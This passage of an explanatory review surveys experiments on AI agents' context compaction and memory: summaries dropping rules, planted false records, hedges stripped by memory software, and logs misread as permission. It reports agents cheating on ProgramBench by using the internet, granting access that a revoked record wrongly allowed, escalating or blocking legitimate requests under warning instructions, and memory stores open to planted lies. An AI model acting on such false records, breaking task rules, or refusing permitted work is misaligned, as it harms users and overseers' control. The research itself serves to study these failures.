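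Salle and colleagues also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token setting. In the baseline, the agent's own model wrote the summary. The alternatives cleared old tool outputs, saved the full history to a file, removed the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, or used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summary. None clearly beat the baseline. Removing the reasoning and using Haiku's summaries each lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but neither clearly hurt Claude Opus 4.6.

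Saving the full history to a file did not raise the scores, although in principle it let the agent recover anything that had been left out. GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete copy helps only if the agent opens it, as with the Village agents' outside files.

These results come from three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each task and setting. The researchers counted only runs that produced a valid submission, and repeated failed runs until they had enough successes. Failures were common in ProgramBench and PostTrainBench. The scores therefore can't rule out small effects, or that a setting makes more runs fail without affecting the ones that succeed.

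### Rules disappear while the work continues

The ProgramBench instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or base its version on the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to provide constraints that should persist. Once a rule was missing from one summary, there was usually nothing to restore it from in the next.

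Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus also compacted far less often, so the GPT models probably wrote most of the later summaries. Some of the increase in missing rules from the first summary to the tenth may therefore reflect which models were still compacting, rather than losses within each run.

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's access to its files. The agent can find omitted code on disk, much as an AppWorld agent can look up a lost phone number, but the rules were only in the conversation. Such benchmarks are therefore poor tests of compaction, because their scores mostly measure whether the agent finished the job.

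This explains why lost details of the work do little harm, but not why summaries leave out rules more often than goals, since the goal is also in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the work, and that it can continue without the rules, but they haven't tested this directly.

A similar pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions, mostly outside benchmark conditions. A model extracted 269 user constraints from the text before compaction and checked whether the next summary included them. The summaries omitted 6.2 percent of requirements for what to build, 35.9 percent of instructions on how to work, and 36.8 percent of limits on what to change.

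Overall, the summaries in these sessions kept 81 percent of the constraints, or about 75 percent under a stricter judge, compared with an average of 17 percent in CONPACT. The sessions used Claude Code and different models from CONPACT's. Their users also presumably gave instructions relevant to the work, whereas CONPACT inserted unrelated ones into old histories. The 81 percent is probably a better guide to ordinary coding sessions, though it comes from a small sample.

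### Whether the lost rules were broken

Salle and colleagues then checked what the agents did after each ProgramBench compaction, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. When a summary lacked a rule, the agent broke that rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent). When the summary included the rule, it did so in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3 percent). All 26 violations involved internet access. With so few violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

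The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 29 percent of those missing from the summary (7 of 24) and 19 percent of those in it (26 of 137). Half of the missing constraints never became relevant again.

The timing of the cheating depended on the model. The paper's main text suggests that cheating began before the first compaction, but its detailed counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which first cheated before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations. In 9 of GPT-5.4's 11 runs with violations, the model first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. But GPT-5.4's summaries dropped rules so often that this order of events would be common even if the omissions had no effect.

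The inbox experiment produced a much clearer difference, possibly because its task led directly to the forbidden action. An agent sorting unwanted emails could delete them at any point, while an agent rebuilding a program may never need the internet, so the same omission can be destructive in the first task and harmless in the second.

### Shortening without rewriting

Observation masking replaces old tool outputs with a brief placeholder and keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. It resembles Inspect's removal of old tool results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summaries on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Tool outputs made up about 84 percent of an average turn, so masking those older than the last ten turns saved a lot of space.

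With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the strongest model tested, the agent solved 54.8 percent of tasks with masking at $0.61 per task, 53.8 percent with summaries at $0.64, and 53.4 percent with the full history at $1.29. But Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning did worse with both methods, solving 36.4 percent with masking and 31.4 percent with summaries, compared with 40.4 percent with the full history.

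Masking leaves users' instructions in place, but it can keep an agent's mistaken comment while removing the output that contradicts it. The history still grows, but more slowly, so a long enough session will need another method too. Lindenbauer and colleagues kept the original task instructions in the input under both methods, so their comparison can't show whether masking protects those instructions better than summaries do.

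In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) propose a method that keeps the history below a fixed size. The agent marks each stretch of work as exploration or action and lists the explorations each action relied on. When the history grows too long, the software first removes old actions, since their effects are already saved in files. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that depended on it. It never removes a user's message, and if the history still doesn't fit, it reports the problem.

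This design would have kept Yue's instruction in the model's input, though that doesn't guarantee the model would have obeyed it, as the CONPACT results with full histories show. The method also depends on correct labels from the agent, because a missing dependency can make the software remove information that is still needed. Semenov and Dorofeev argue that their method avoids the errors that summaries introduce because no model runs during removal. But the agent writes a description of what it learned from each exploration, and that description can remain after the evidence is removed, so a false description could persist like a false line in a summary.

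In the main test, an agent running on GPT-5.4 completed 89 tasks in one session with a limit of 80,000 tokens. Its average accuracy was 68.25 percent, compared with 68.40 percent when each task had a fresh session, so the accumulated history did little harm. But the tasks were unrelated and the agent didn't need to remember earlier ones, so the result doesn't show whether it retained what it would need in connected work.

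A small comparison of compaction and structured removal on three software projects with connected tasks addresses that question more directly, though the researchers ran each method only once per project. Structured removal cost 23 percent less than compaction, and the agent completed the tasks with both methods in two of the projects. In the third, which involved the Linux kernel, compaction dropped details of the first task that the agent needed for the second, so it had to explore the code again. With structured removal, the agent kept those details but later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed help from a person.

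## Experiments that plant one false record and follow it

Several research groups tested the effect of a false record by writing a known error into an agent's memory and comparing the results with those of an otherwise identical copy whose memory was correct.

The AppWorld failures that Min and Chen traced might have happened even without the summary entries. Comparing the two copies removes that doubt. If one copy fails more often than the other, the cause is either the error or chance, and chance matters less as the number of cases grows. The researchers also know exactly where the error began because they planted it, whereas an observer has to work that out afterwards.

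*StateWise* (2026) tested an agent on 150 tasks with one record correct, false or removed, and everything else unchanged. With the false record, the agent completed fewer tasks and took more unsafe actions than with the correct one. Removing the record cut the rate of unsafe actions to 9.3 percent but did little to restore task completion, because the agent then lacked information it needed. The result might be different for a record that forbids something, as in the inbox experiment, where the missing instruction had protected the emails.

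### Two ways for an error to continue

A wrong answer from an assistant can affect the rest of a conversation if the software saves it to memory, or if the user believes it and bases the next question on it. Suppose the bakery's agent wrongly tells the owner that the flour will arrive on Thursday. The software may save that date to the memory file. Even if it doesn't, the owner may ask which loaves to bake on Friday, a question that assumes the flour will arrive on Thursday.

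Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two pathways. They wrote a correct and a false version of the same answer, as alike as possible apart from one statement. One version went to the software that updates the memory, and one went to a model playing the user, which wrote the next question. Either could receive either version, so there were four parallel histories:

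| Share of cases showing the error | Version used to update the memory | Version shown to the user |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_{cc}$ | Correct | Correct |
| $Y_{ec}$ | False | Correct |
| $Y_{ce}$ | Correct | False |
| $Y_{ee}$ | False | False |

After that, each history continued on its own. The researchers compared the four at each later turn:

$\text{Total effect} = Y_{ee} - Y_{cc}$

$\text{Memory effect} = Y_{ec} - Y_{cc}$

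$\text{Question effect} = Y_{ce} - Y_{cc}$

$\text{Interaction} = \text{Total effect} - \text{Memory effect} - \text{Question effect}$

Suppose, using invented rates, that the error appears in 2 percent of replies when the history is correct, because the model sometimes makes the same mistake unaided. It appears in 50 percent when only the memory received the false answer, 20 percent when only the user did, and 56 percent when both did. The total effect is 54 percentage points, the memory effect 48 and the question effect 18. The interaction is 54 − 48 − 18, or −12 points. It is negative because in some conversations either pathway alone would have produced the error, so the second added nothing.

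### How long the error lasted

Xiao and colleagues used 144 conversations of 15 turns each, covering six kinds of information such as preferences, plans and routines. They planted the error at turn 3 and followed it for the remaining 12 turns. Two models answered, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct. Both are small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). In the main test, the software updated a single running memory after every turn.

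One turn after the error, its total effect on ordinary replies was 58.4 points for Qwen and 64.2 for OLMo. By the twelfth turn, it had fallen to 4.0 and 6.7 points. Part of this decline probably came from the conversation moving on to other subjects, so the researchers also asked about the fact directly at every turn, outside the conversation. In the answers to these questions, the error at first raised the false statement's frequency by 94.4 points for Qwen and 76.7 for OLMo, and the effect faded more slowly than in ordinary replies. The error could thus remain in memory and affect the answer to a later relevant question, even after it had nearly disappeared from ordinary replies.

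One turn after the error, Qwen's probabilities had also shifted towards the false answer by 2.7 bits per token, which makes each token of the false answer about 6.6 times as likely, on average, relative to the correct one. Such a shift can persist even when the model still gives the right answer.

Errors that entered through the memory generally lasted longer than those from the user's question. The interaction was mostly negative or near zero, as in the invented example.

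How long an error stayed in memory also depended on the memory's design. Xiao and colleagues tested a second kind of memory, which saved each exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three that best matched the current question. The false entry stayed in this store, whereas the running memory gradually lost it. Repeated updates can remove a false statement without the model noticing that it is false, and they presumably remove true statements too.

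These figures describe errors that had already reached the memory. The researchers kept only conversations in which the false answer produced a false memory and the correct answer produced a clean one, which left 125 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. This selection is why the memory contained the error in every case at the first turn. The researchers also used a model to judge whether a text contained the error. A second model agreed with 91.9 percent of the 35,280 judgments and generally found fewer errors, but using the second model's judgments did not reverse the direction of any total effect.

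A more capable model may be harder to mislead, at least about things it already knows. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which false memories changed 34.5 percent of Phi3-14b's answers to multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, but none of GPT-5.4-Mini's. A model can't learn from training, however, when a particular bakery's flour will arrive. In Li and colleagues' shared-store experiment, which used invented facts, even Claude Opus 5 almost always repeated a false statement when no other statement competed with it.

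### Repairing the memory or the conversation

In another test with Qwen, Xiao and colleagues let the error spread for two turns and then repaired the memory, the conversation history, or both. They measured how often Qwen still stated the error when answering direct questions, compared with when the history had never contained it.

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
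| Conversation history | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory worked much better than repairing the conversation, but neither was enough alone. An error left in one may be copied back into the other, as with the goals and summaries in the Pokémon run.

The researchers knew which statement was false and what the memory should have contained, and they repaired it soon after the error. An operator who discovers a bad note weeks later has neither advantage, so the 98.3 percent is better read as what a perfect, early repair can achieve.

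### A false detail against a missing one

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of false and missing details. The researchers used an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images, running on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. From 20 sets of conversations, they chose questions that the assistant answered correctly and edited the records that held the answers. They either removed the needed fact (an omission) or replaced it with a plausible wrong value (a distortion). After the software had applied all its later updates to the edited memory, they asked the questions again.

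In one case, the user had asked how much a warehouse near an airport could shorten delivery times, and the answer had been 20 to 40 percent. The edited record replaced that figure with "a significant amount". When the researchers asked how large the reduction was, the assistant replied, "A significant amount," and gave no sign that a number was missing.

Any change to a record can alter what the model writes later, even if the facts stay the same. The researchers therefore ran a control copy in which they had only reordered the record's sentences, and subtracted its failures from those of the copy with the false record.

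| | Omission | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Edits tested | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end | 65% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that quoted the edited record | 62% | 97% |
| Wrong answers after the error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers in the control | 3% | 2% |
| Rise in failures over the control | 25 points | 43 points |
| Rise with no other evidence in memory | 59 points | 68 points |
| Rise with other evidence in memory | 5 points | 10 points |

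Distortions were more likely than omissions to survive and to cause a wrong answer. But the overall gap of 18 points exaggerates the difference, because omissions had a better chance of recovery. Other evidence was available for 62 percent of the omissions and only 44 percent of the distortions. If those shares had been equal, the gap would have been about 7 points.

That adjustment may go too far. Jiang and colleagues counted a case as having other evidence if the assistant still answered correctly from its usual records, including the edited one. If the assistant used a false value even though another record had the correct one, the case would have counted as having no other evidence, and the method would have missed some of the damage that distortions do. The definition also partly explains why the rises were only 5 and 10 points, since the assistant had already passed a similar test in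 those cases.

Whether a model quotes the false record may matter as much as how often it fails. After a distortion, nearly every wrong answer quoted the false record, so a user who asked for the source would have received apparent support for the error. Omissions are sometimes easier to recognise. *Conversational Hallucination Drift* (Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya) describes the omissions among its 500 labelled questions as cases in which the model acknowledged that it hadn't found the information. But the warehouse example shows that an omission can go unrecognised when vague wording fills the gap. MemDoctor's failure rates don't separate admissions of ignorance from confident wrong answers, which would affect a user very differently.

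Jiang and colleagues also asked the same model to find and repair the planted errors. Without being told that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the distortions. In a test with up to five rounds, the model learned after the first round that its answer was wrong. It identified the stage where the error began for 57 percent of distortions and 68 percent of omissions. But omissions were harder to recover from, and the model eventually answered correctly after only 30 percent of them, compared with 67 percent of distortions.

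Automatic repair also spoils some correct answers when nobody tells the model which answers are wrong. In a larger test with a 4-billion-parameter model, it fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers and spoiled 44 of 1,244 correct ones. Jiang and colleagues note that repair can't catch an error that every record and earlier version repeats, because the memory then contains nothing to contradict it.

### Where errors arise without planting

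Other studies let memory systems make their own mistakes and looked for the stage where the mistakes began. These systems extract facts from a conversation, update the stored facts as new information arrives, and retrieve some of them to answer a question.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested the first two stages and the final answers separately. They wrote conversations for 20 simulated users, with about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store and 3,467 questions. The conversations also included false statements by the assistant that the user neither confirmed nor corrected. These results are for the shorter of two versions of the test:

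| System | Facts extracted | Assistant's false statements ignored | Updates missed | Updates wrong | Answers missing | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 56.8% | 74.0% | 0.5% | 27.8% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 80.8% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 44.9% | 37.5% | 0.4% | 17.6% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 51.8% | 82.5% | 1.2% | 23.7% | 22.2% |
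| Zep | Not tested | Not tested | 52.3% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 21.9% |

At the update stage, nearly all the errors were omissions. The researchers caution that this doesn't show the systems are good at avoiding false updates, because many facts never reached that stage after the software failed to extract them. A missed update can do as much harm as a false record, because it leaves an outdated record in place.

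MemOS stored the largest share of the true facts, but it also stored more than half of the assistant's false statements. Memobase ignored most of the false statements but also missed most of the facts. When the researchers added irrelevant conversation to bring each history to about a million tokens, MemOS extracted 81.9 percent of the facts but ignored only 28.9 percent of the false statements, and Mem0's extraction rate fell to 3.2 percent. Several of HaluMem's researchers also wrote the paper that introduced MemOS, so independent tests would be useful.

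In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from wrong answers. They ran four systems on existing benchmarks, collected 1,514 failures, and examined cases by hand until they had 40 system errors from each system. One system stored raw pieces of conversation without extracting anything, so it had no extraction errors, but it often failed to retrieve the right piece. Mem0's failures more often began in extraction or updating. All four systems sometimes answered wrongly even with the necessary evidence in context.

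Some of Mem0's updates damaged correct records, either by dropping a detail or by making the record false. In one, a note that a user had bought a tennis racket from a sports store downtown became a note about improving at tennis with a new racket, which left out the store. In another, a later message about a second car show changed the date of the first, so the memory merged two visits into one. These examples come from a model-written report that, according to Deng and colleagues, may contain minor inaccuracies.

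When the researchers used the stage they had located to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, the system's score rose from 59.1 to 66.7 percent. Rewriting the prompts without that information lowered the score to 44.7 percent.

MemDoctor reports a similar analysis of 467 natural failures, of which 394 were traceable. Of those 394, 34 percent began in retrieval, 18 percent in writing the record, 10 percent in updating it, and 38 percent in answering. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) attributes a larger share to answering. In three memory systems, 61 to 62 percent of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant record. The proportions evidently depend on the system and the questions, so a single breakdown for all agents would be misleading.

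Some apparent memory failures were due to faults in the benchmark. While collecting their 160 system errors, Deng and colleagues found 67 cases in which the benchmark's question, answer or evidence was faulty. Disagreement between pairs of labellers ranged from 3 to 46 percent.

### What planted errors leave unknown about frequency

Jiang and colleagues tested 133 distortions and 130 omissions because those were the edits that passed their checks. These counts don't measure how often each kind occurs naturally, and total harm depends on both frequency and damage per error. Given their overall figures of 43 points for distortions and 25 for omissions, omissions would cause more failures if they were more than about 1.7 times as common as distortions.

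HaluMem suggests that omissions may well be that common during extraction. Every system but one stored fewer than half of the facts it should have, while entries that matched one of those facts were 86 to 92 percent accurate. But multiplying these rates by MemDoctor's effects would be wrong, because each planted error concerned a fact that a later question needed, whereas many of the facts a real system misses may never matter. HaluMem also simulated its users, so its counts can't establish the rates in ordinary use.

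Planted errors tend to be simpler than natural ones. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives the example of changing a stored preference from black running shoes to red ones. Only the colour is wrong, and the model has no reason to favour red. The search for tea in Pokémon, by contrast, began with a belief from the model's own training. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so their results don't show how much harder it is to remove a mistake that the model already finds plausible and has written down in several places.

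## Experiments on why agents trust what their records say

An agent could act on a false record because it trusts the source, because the wording sounds certain, or because it has nothing to compare the record with. Experiments from 2026 varied these conditions separately. Most gave an agent a statement about what someone was allowed to do, then counted how often the agent acted on it when it shouldn't have.

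### A promotion that was later revoked

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, wrote work conversations in which someone mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, had become an admin. By the time Alice asked for access, she was only a viewer (the four access levels were viewer, editor, admin and owner). Two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, extracted facts from the conversations, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read those facts before deciding on her requests.

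When the conversation also included the revocation, both products recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. In the other version, the revocation happened in a conversation that the products did not receive. Both products kept the promotion as a fact every time, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with Mem0's records and 75 percent with LangMem's.

Mem0's record gave a date for the promotion ("around June 19, 2026") but didn't show when anyone had last checked it. Someone who can write to an agent's memory can also exploit this weakness by planting a confidently worded lie.

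The exact percentages mean little because they come from four invented conversations with four requests each, and they depend on how many requests went beyond a viewer's access. A careful company also wouldn't let an agent grant access from memory alone, but Kwon chose the task because it makes an agent's reliance on memory easy to see.

### What the memory software did to the wording

Kwon also phrased the false promotion as five different remarks, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Mem0 and LangMem turned all five into plain statements of fact, like "Alice was promoted to admin last week." A third store, which saved each message word for word, turned none of them into such statements. Kwon concludes that consolidation turns hedged remarks into confident statements.

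This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the casual remarks expressed doubt, so the software had no "probably" to remove. The scoring also counted a record as a flat fact if it had no word attributing the claim to someone, such as "said", "noted" or "user:". The word-for-word store put "user:" in front of every message, so it would have scored zero on any remark. The test shows that the two products dropped the speaker and the casual tone.

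In a smaller test with real hedges, Zep, a memory product that stores facts as a network of dated links, turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact in 11 of 12 attempts, though it kept the original message alongside. It never did this with "probably an admin" in 12 attempts. In another test, Kwon instructed the model that extracts facts to preserve any doubt in the original. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45 to 10 percent, and the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. Under its ordinary instructions, the model had evidently removed some hedges that affected the agent's decisions.

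When the store kept remarks word for word, Sonnet stopped making wrong grants, but the other four models granted as many requests as before. The stored remark contained no hedge, so Sonnet must have reacted to its tone or to the fact that a user had made it.

### Flat and hedged versions of one claim

To separate the effect of the claim's wording from that of its source, Kwon left out the memory software and put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's input. The table shows the share of all requests that the agent wrongly granted.

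| Claim in the agent's input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Flat, attributed to the "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Reportedly" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| "Probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
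| "Rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The repeated 0.81 comes from the list of requests. In 81 percent of them, Alice asked for something that an admin may have but a viewer may not, so any agent that fully accepted the claim scored exactly 0.81. The five matching scores therefore show complete belief in the claim, not separate measurements that happen to agree.

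It is also the highest possible score, which limits what the test can show about sources. The flat statement already persuaded every model, so adding an official source could not increase the effect. Official-sounding wording made a very large difference in the experiments by Xie and colleagues described earlier, where a bare claim rarely spread. Kwon's result supports the narrower conclusion that attributing a flat claim to an ordinary user seldom makes an agent more cautious.

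A general tendency to grant requests could have produced the same pattern. Kwon therefore reversed the test, giving three of the models a false record that Alice was only a viewer when she was an admin. All three wrongly denied every request when the record stated this flatly. When the record added "probably" or "rumor has it", Sonnet and Llama stopped doing so, but GPT-4o mini still denied everything.

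"Reportedly" had almost no effect, though it marks the information as second-hand. Kwon checked the models' explanations for 19 grants each and found that GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 but still granted access. The effect of similar phrases varied by model. For example, "I heard" stopped Sonnet from granting any requests but had no effect on Llama. The much newer GPT-5.4 did better, wrongly granting an average of 5 percent of requests across three hearsay phrases.

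Hedged wording helped less in a second task, where an agent approved expenses from a budget that its record overstated. Figures stated without a hedge led to wrong approvals in 38 percent of cases, again the maximum, whatever source the record named. With "probably around", Sonnet still wrongly approved 33 percent and Llama 30 percent. An agent that has to compare an expense with a number may use the number and ignore the hedge. Three of the five main models date from 2024, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current agents.

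### Adding a label or a warning

Software could leave a flat record as it is and add a note that nobody has verified it. In the access task, this helped some models a lot and others not at all. The last column below shows the drawback, which is that the agent escalated (declined to decide and passed the request on) when the record was correct.

| Model | Wrong grants, no label | Wrong grants, "unverified" label | Needless escalations with the label |
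|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

When Mem0 wrote the records, the order nearly reversed. Sonnet, the most cautious model in the table, made wrong grants on 52 percent of requests despite the label, more than any other model. Kwon suggests that a label is easy to ignore because the sentence beside it remains just as confident, whereas "probably" changes the claim itself. That may be part of the explanation, but small differences in wording also mattered. In one budget test, GPT-4o mini ignored a note that the figure "was never reconciled", but in another, very similar wording stopped all of the model's wrong approvals.

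A stronger instruction told the agents that the record was unreliable and that they must escalate any decision that depended on it. This stopped the wrong grants in every model, but when Kwon tried the instruction with correct records, the agents escalated all those requests too. The record was their only information about Alice's access, so every decision depended on it, and the instruction gave them no way to tell correct records from wrong ones.

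*MemSyco-Bench* found a similar drawback with a milder instruction to use memory only when appropriate. The instruction helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but made the agent worse at personalised tasks, where the memory was valid and useful. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" lowered average performance with every memory system tested.

### A second source to compare with

Kwon then gave the agent a company directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama decided every request correctly and escalated none. They used the directory even when the false record was stated flatly, with no warning, so the improvement came from having something to compare the record with.

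The test made the comparison easy because the directory was always right, and the instructions called it authoritative and told the agent to check against it. In ordinary work, an agent may have two conflicting statements and no instruction on which to prefer.

In *MemSyco-Bench*, agents often handled such conflicts badly. In one of its tasks, verified evidence, such as the specifications of two laptops, conflicts with a memory that the user likes the worse one. A memory system called A-Mem retrieved both the evidence and the memory every time, but having both in the input was not enough for every model. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, only 26 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 83 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

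A model can also check a claim against what it learned in training, but that knowledge doesn't always prevail. In a preliminary test, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions without changing the questions themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1 to 40.2 percent.

### Records that lose their source

Even a true record can mislead if it no longer shows who made the statement. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this "authority collapse" in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Consolidation keeps a claim but drops the source information that determined what an agent could do with it. A user might tell an agent that they live in Seattle, or an outside document might mention it without the user confirming it. Both can become the record "The user lives in Seattle", but only the user's own statement should allow the agent to change their profile.

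The researchers built 350 pairs of histories. The two histories in each pair had the same claim and the same later task, but in one the user made the claim, and in the other it came from another source, such as a tool, a document or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing products, with seven models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

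Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining one, the software saved none of the claims that lacked the user's backing. On average, the software turned 17.8 percent of such claims into records that overstated their source's authority, saved 8.2 percent with their limits intact, and did not save the other 74 percent.

When the researchers told the software which passage to save, the share of records that implied too much authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent. Leaving passages out had therefore prevented most of the possible errors. A model judged whether each record implied too much authority, so both percentages depend partly on its judgment.

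A separate test gave agents the finished records and checked their exact tool calls instead of using a model as judge. When the record didn't show its source, agents took the action in 50.3 percent of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4 percent of cases where it was allowed, so they could not tell the two apart. When the record named the source, they took it in 40.5 percent of forbidden cases and 53.6 percent of allowed ones. A general warning that memories might be distorted lowered both rates to about 26 percent, so it suppressed permitted actions as much as forbidden ones. Separate labels that software attaches to each record worked much better.

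These results partly contradict Kwon's claim that agents ignore the source. Naming the source made all seven models slightly more careful. These models were newer than most of Kwon's, and the test left them room to improve, whereas Kwon's agents mostly either accepted a claim completely or rejected it.

### Action logs read as permission

An agent's log of its own decisions can also become a false source of authority. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested this with invented histories from purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. One model, the writer, kept a record of who was allowed to do what. Another model, the executor, saw only that record and decided whether to carry out each request.

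In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limited the permission to lunches. Later, the company's purchasing software listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer mistook this category for a change to the permission and added refreshments to the record. The executor then ordered refreshments, which the approver had never allowed.

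To test the effect of action logs, the researchers added one line to the history after each request, stating what the executor had decided, and had the writer update the record, for three rounds. A control received the same number of updates, but with notices that contained no information. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. According to the models that classified these errors, the writer had nearly always read an order, a refusal or an escalation as a grant of permission. At the invented bakery, a writer making this error would read "Butter ordered for Thursday" as proof that the owner allows the agent to order butter.

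The larger harm was to legitimate work. By the third round, the share of legitimate requests that executors carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than 3 points. The loss was greatest in cybersecurity, where the final records also contained fewer genuine permissions (4.4 on average, compared with 5.8). Finance showed no effect. The researchers did not identify which log lines had displaced the genuine permissions, so the link between the invented records and the lost permissions remains unproven.

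Once a false permission was in the record, executors acted on it in 99 percent of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty record with a correct one and repeated the same requests, executors took the same actions in 1 of 390 trials, which shows that the record caused them. The 99 percent rate is less surprising given that the researchers had chosen executors that followed correct records perfectly, and these executors had no other information about the case. Like the directory test, this result shows that an agent's reliance on its record depends heavily on whether it has anything else to consult.

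### The agent's own text and other people's

Agents might also trust their records because they wrote most of them themselves. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's predictions are more certain after its own text than after text by other models, though this shows familiarity, not necessarily trust. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models judge their own actions more leniently. The effect was strong when an action appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation and very weak when the prompt only stated who took it.

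The position of an error can also affect whether a model corrects it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the start of the model's own answer, then let the model continue. The measure was

$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \dfrac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$

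Tsui measured an average blind spot of 64.5 percent in 14 open models. The blind spot is the relative drop in accuracy when an error is the model's own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases with the user's error and 28 of 100 with its own would have a blind spot of 65 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it.

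These errors were planted, and some were as simple as a wrong sum. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made naturally as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The tested models also didn't reason at length before answering. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples that rarely include corrections. Tsui limits the finding to a text's role in the conversation, because the experiment can't separate that role from authorship. When an agent reads a note in a later session, the note usually comes back as a document or a tool result, so the blind spot may not apply to it.

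In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 was more likely to repeat a false claim when it came from a tool result instead of an earlier assistant message. The model had to name the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer. It repeated the wrong code in none of 22 usable trials when an earlier assistant message stated it, and in 14 of 24 when a lookup tool returned it. In a repeat four days later, it gave the wrong code in 0 of 24 trials with the assistant message and 7 of 24 with the tool result.

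Opus 5 often accepted a claim that looked like a retrieved record, but did not favour the same claim when it appeared as its own earlier statement. A memory tool turns an agent's notes into retrieved records, so a guess written on Monday returns on Tuesday as a search result. Adding details to the result, including the label "unchecked", did not help. The model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. When the recorded code was correct, the model used it in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added details.

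A third experiment showed that the model also accepted a wrong code from ordinary text. The user announced two records in advance, one from the tool and one in ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model gave the wrong code in all 60 trials when the ordinary text contained it and in 57 of 60 when the tool result did. It apparently accepted whatever the task presented as evidence. In an earlier run, Opus 5 could also check the code with a reliable tool, and it did so in all 144 trials and never gave a wrong answer.

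Bronder's task was artificial, and the model had no reason to doubt the record, so following it may have been a sensible reading of the instructions. The results are evidence against a simple preference for the agent's own words, at least in this model. But none of these experiments gave an agent a note with the same wording and position in two sessions, once as its own and once as a colleague's.

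## Experiments on memories that are rewritten again and again

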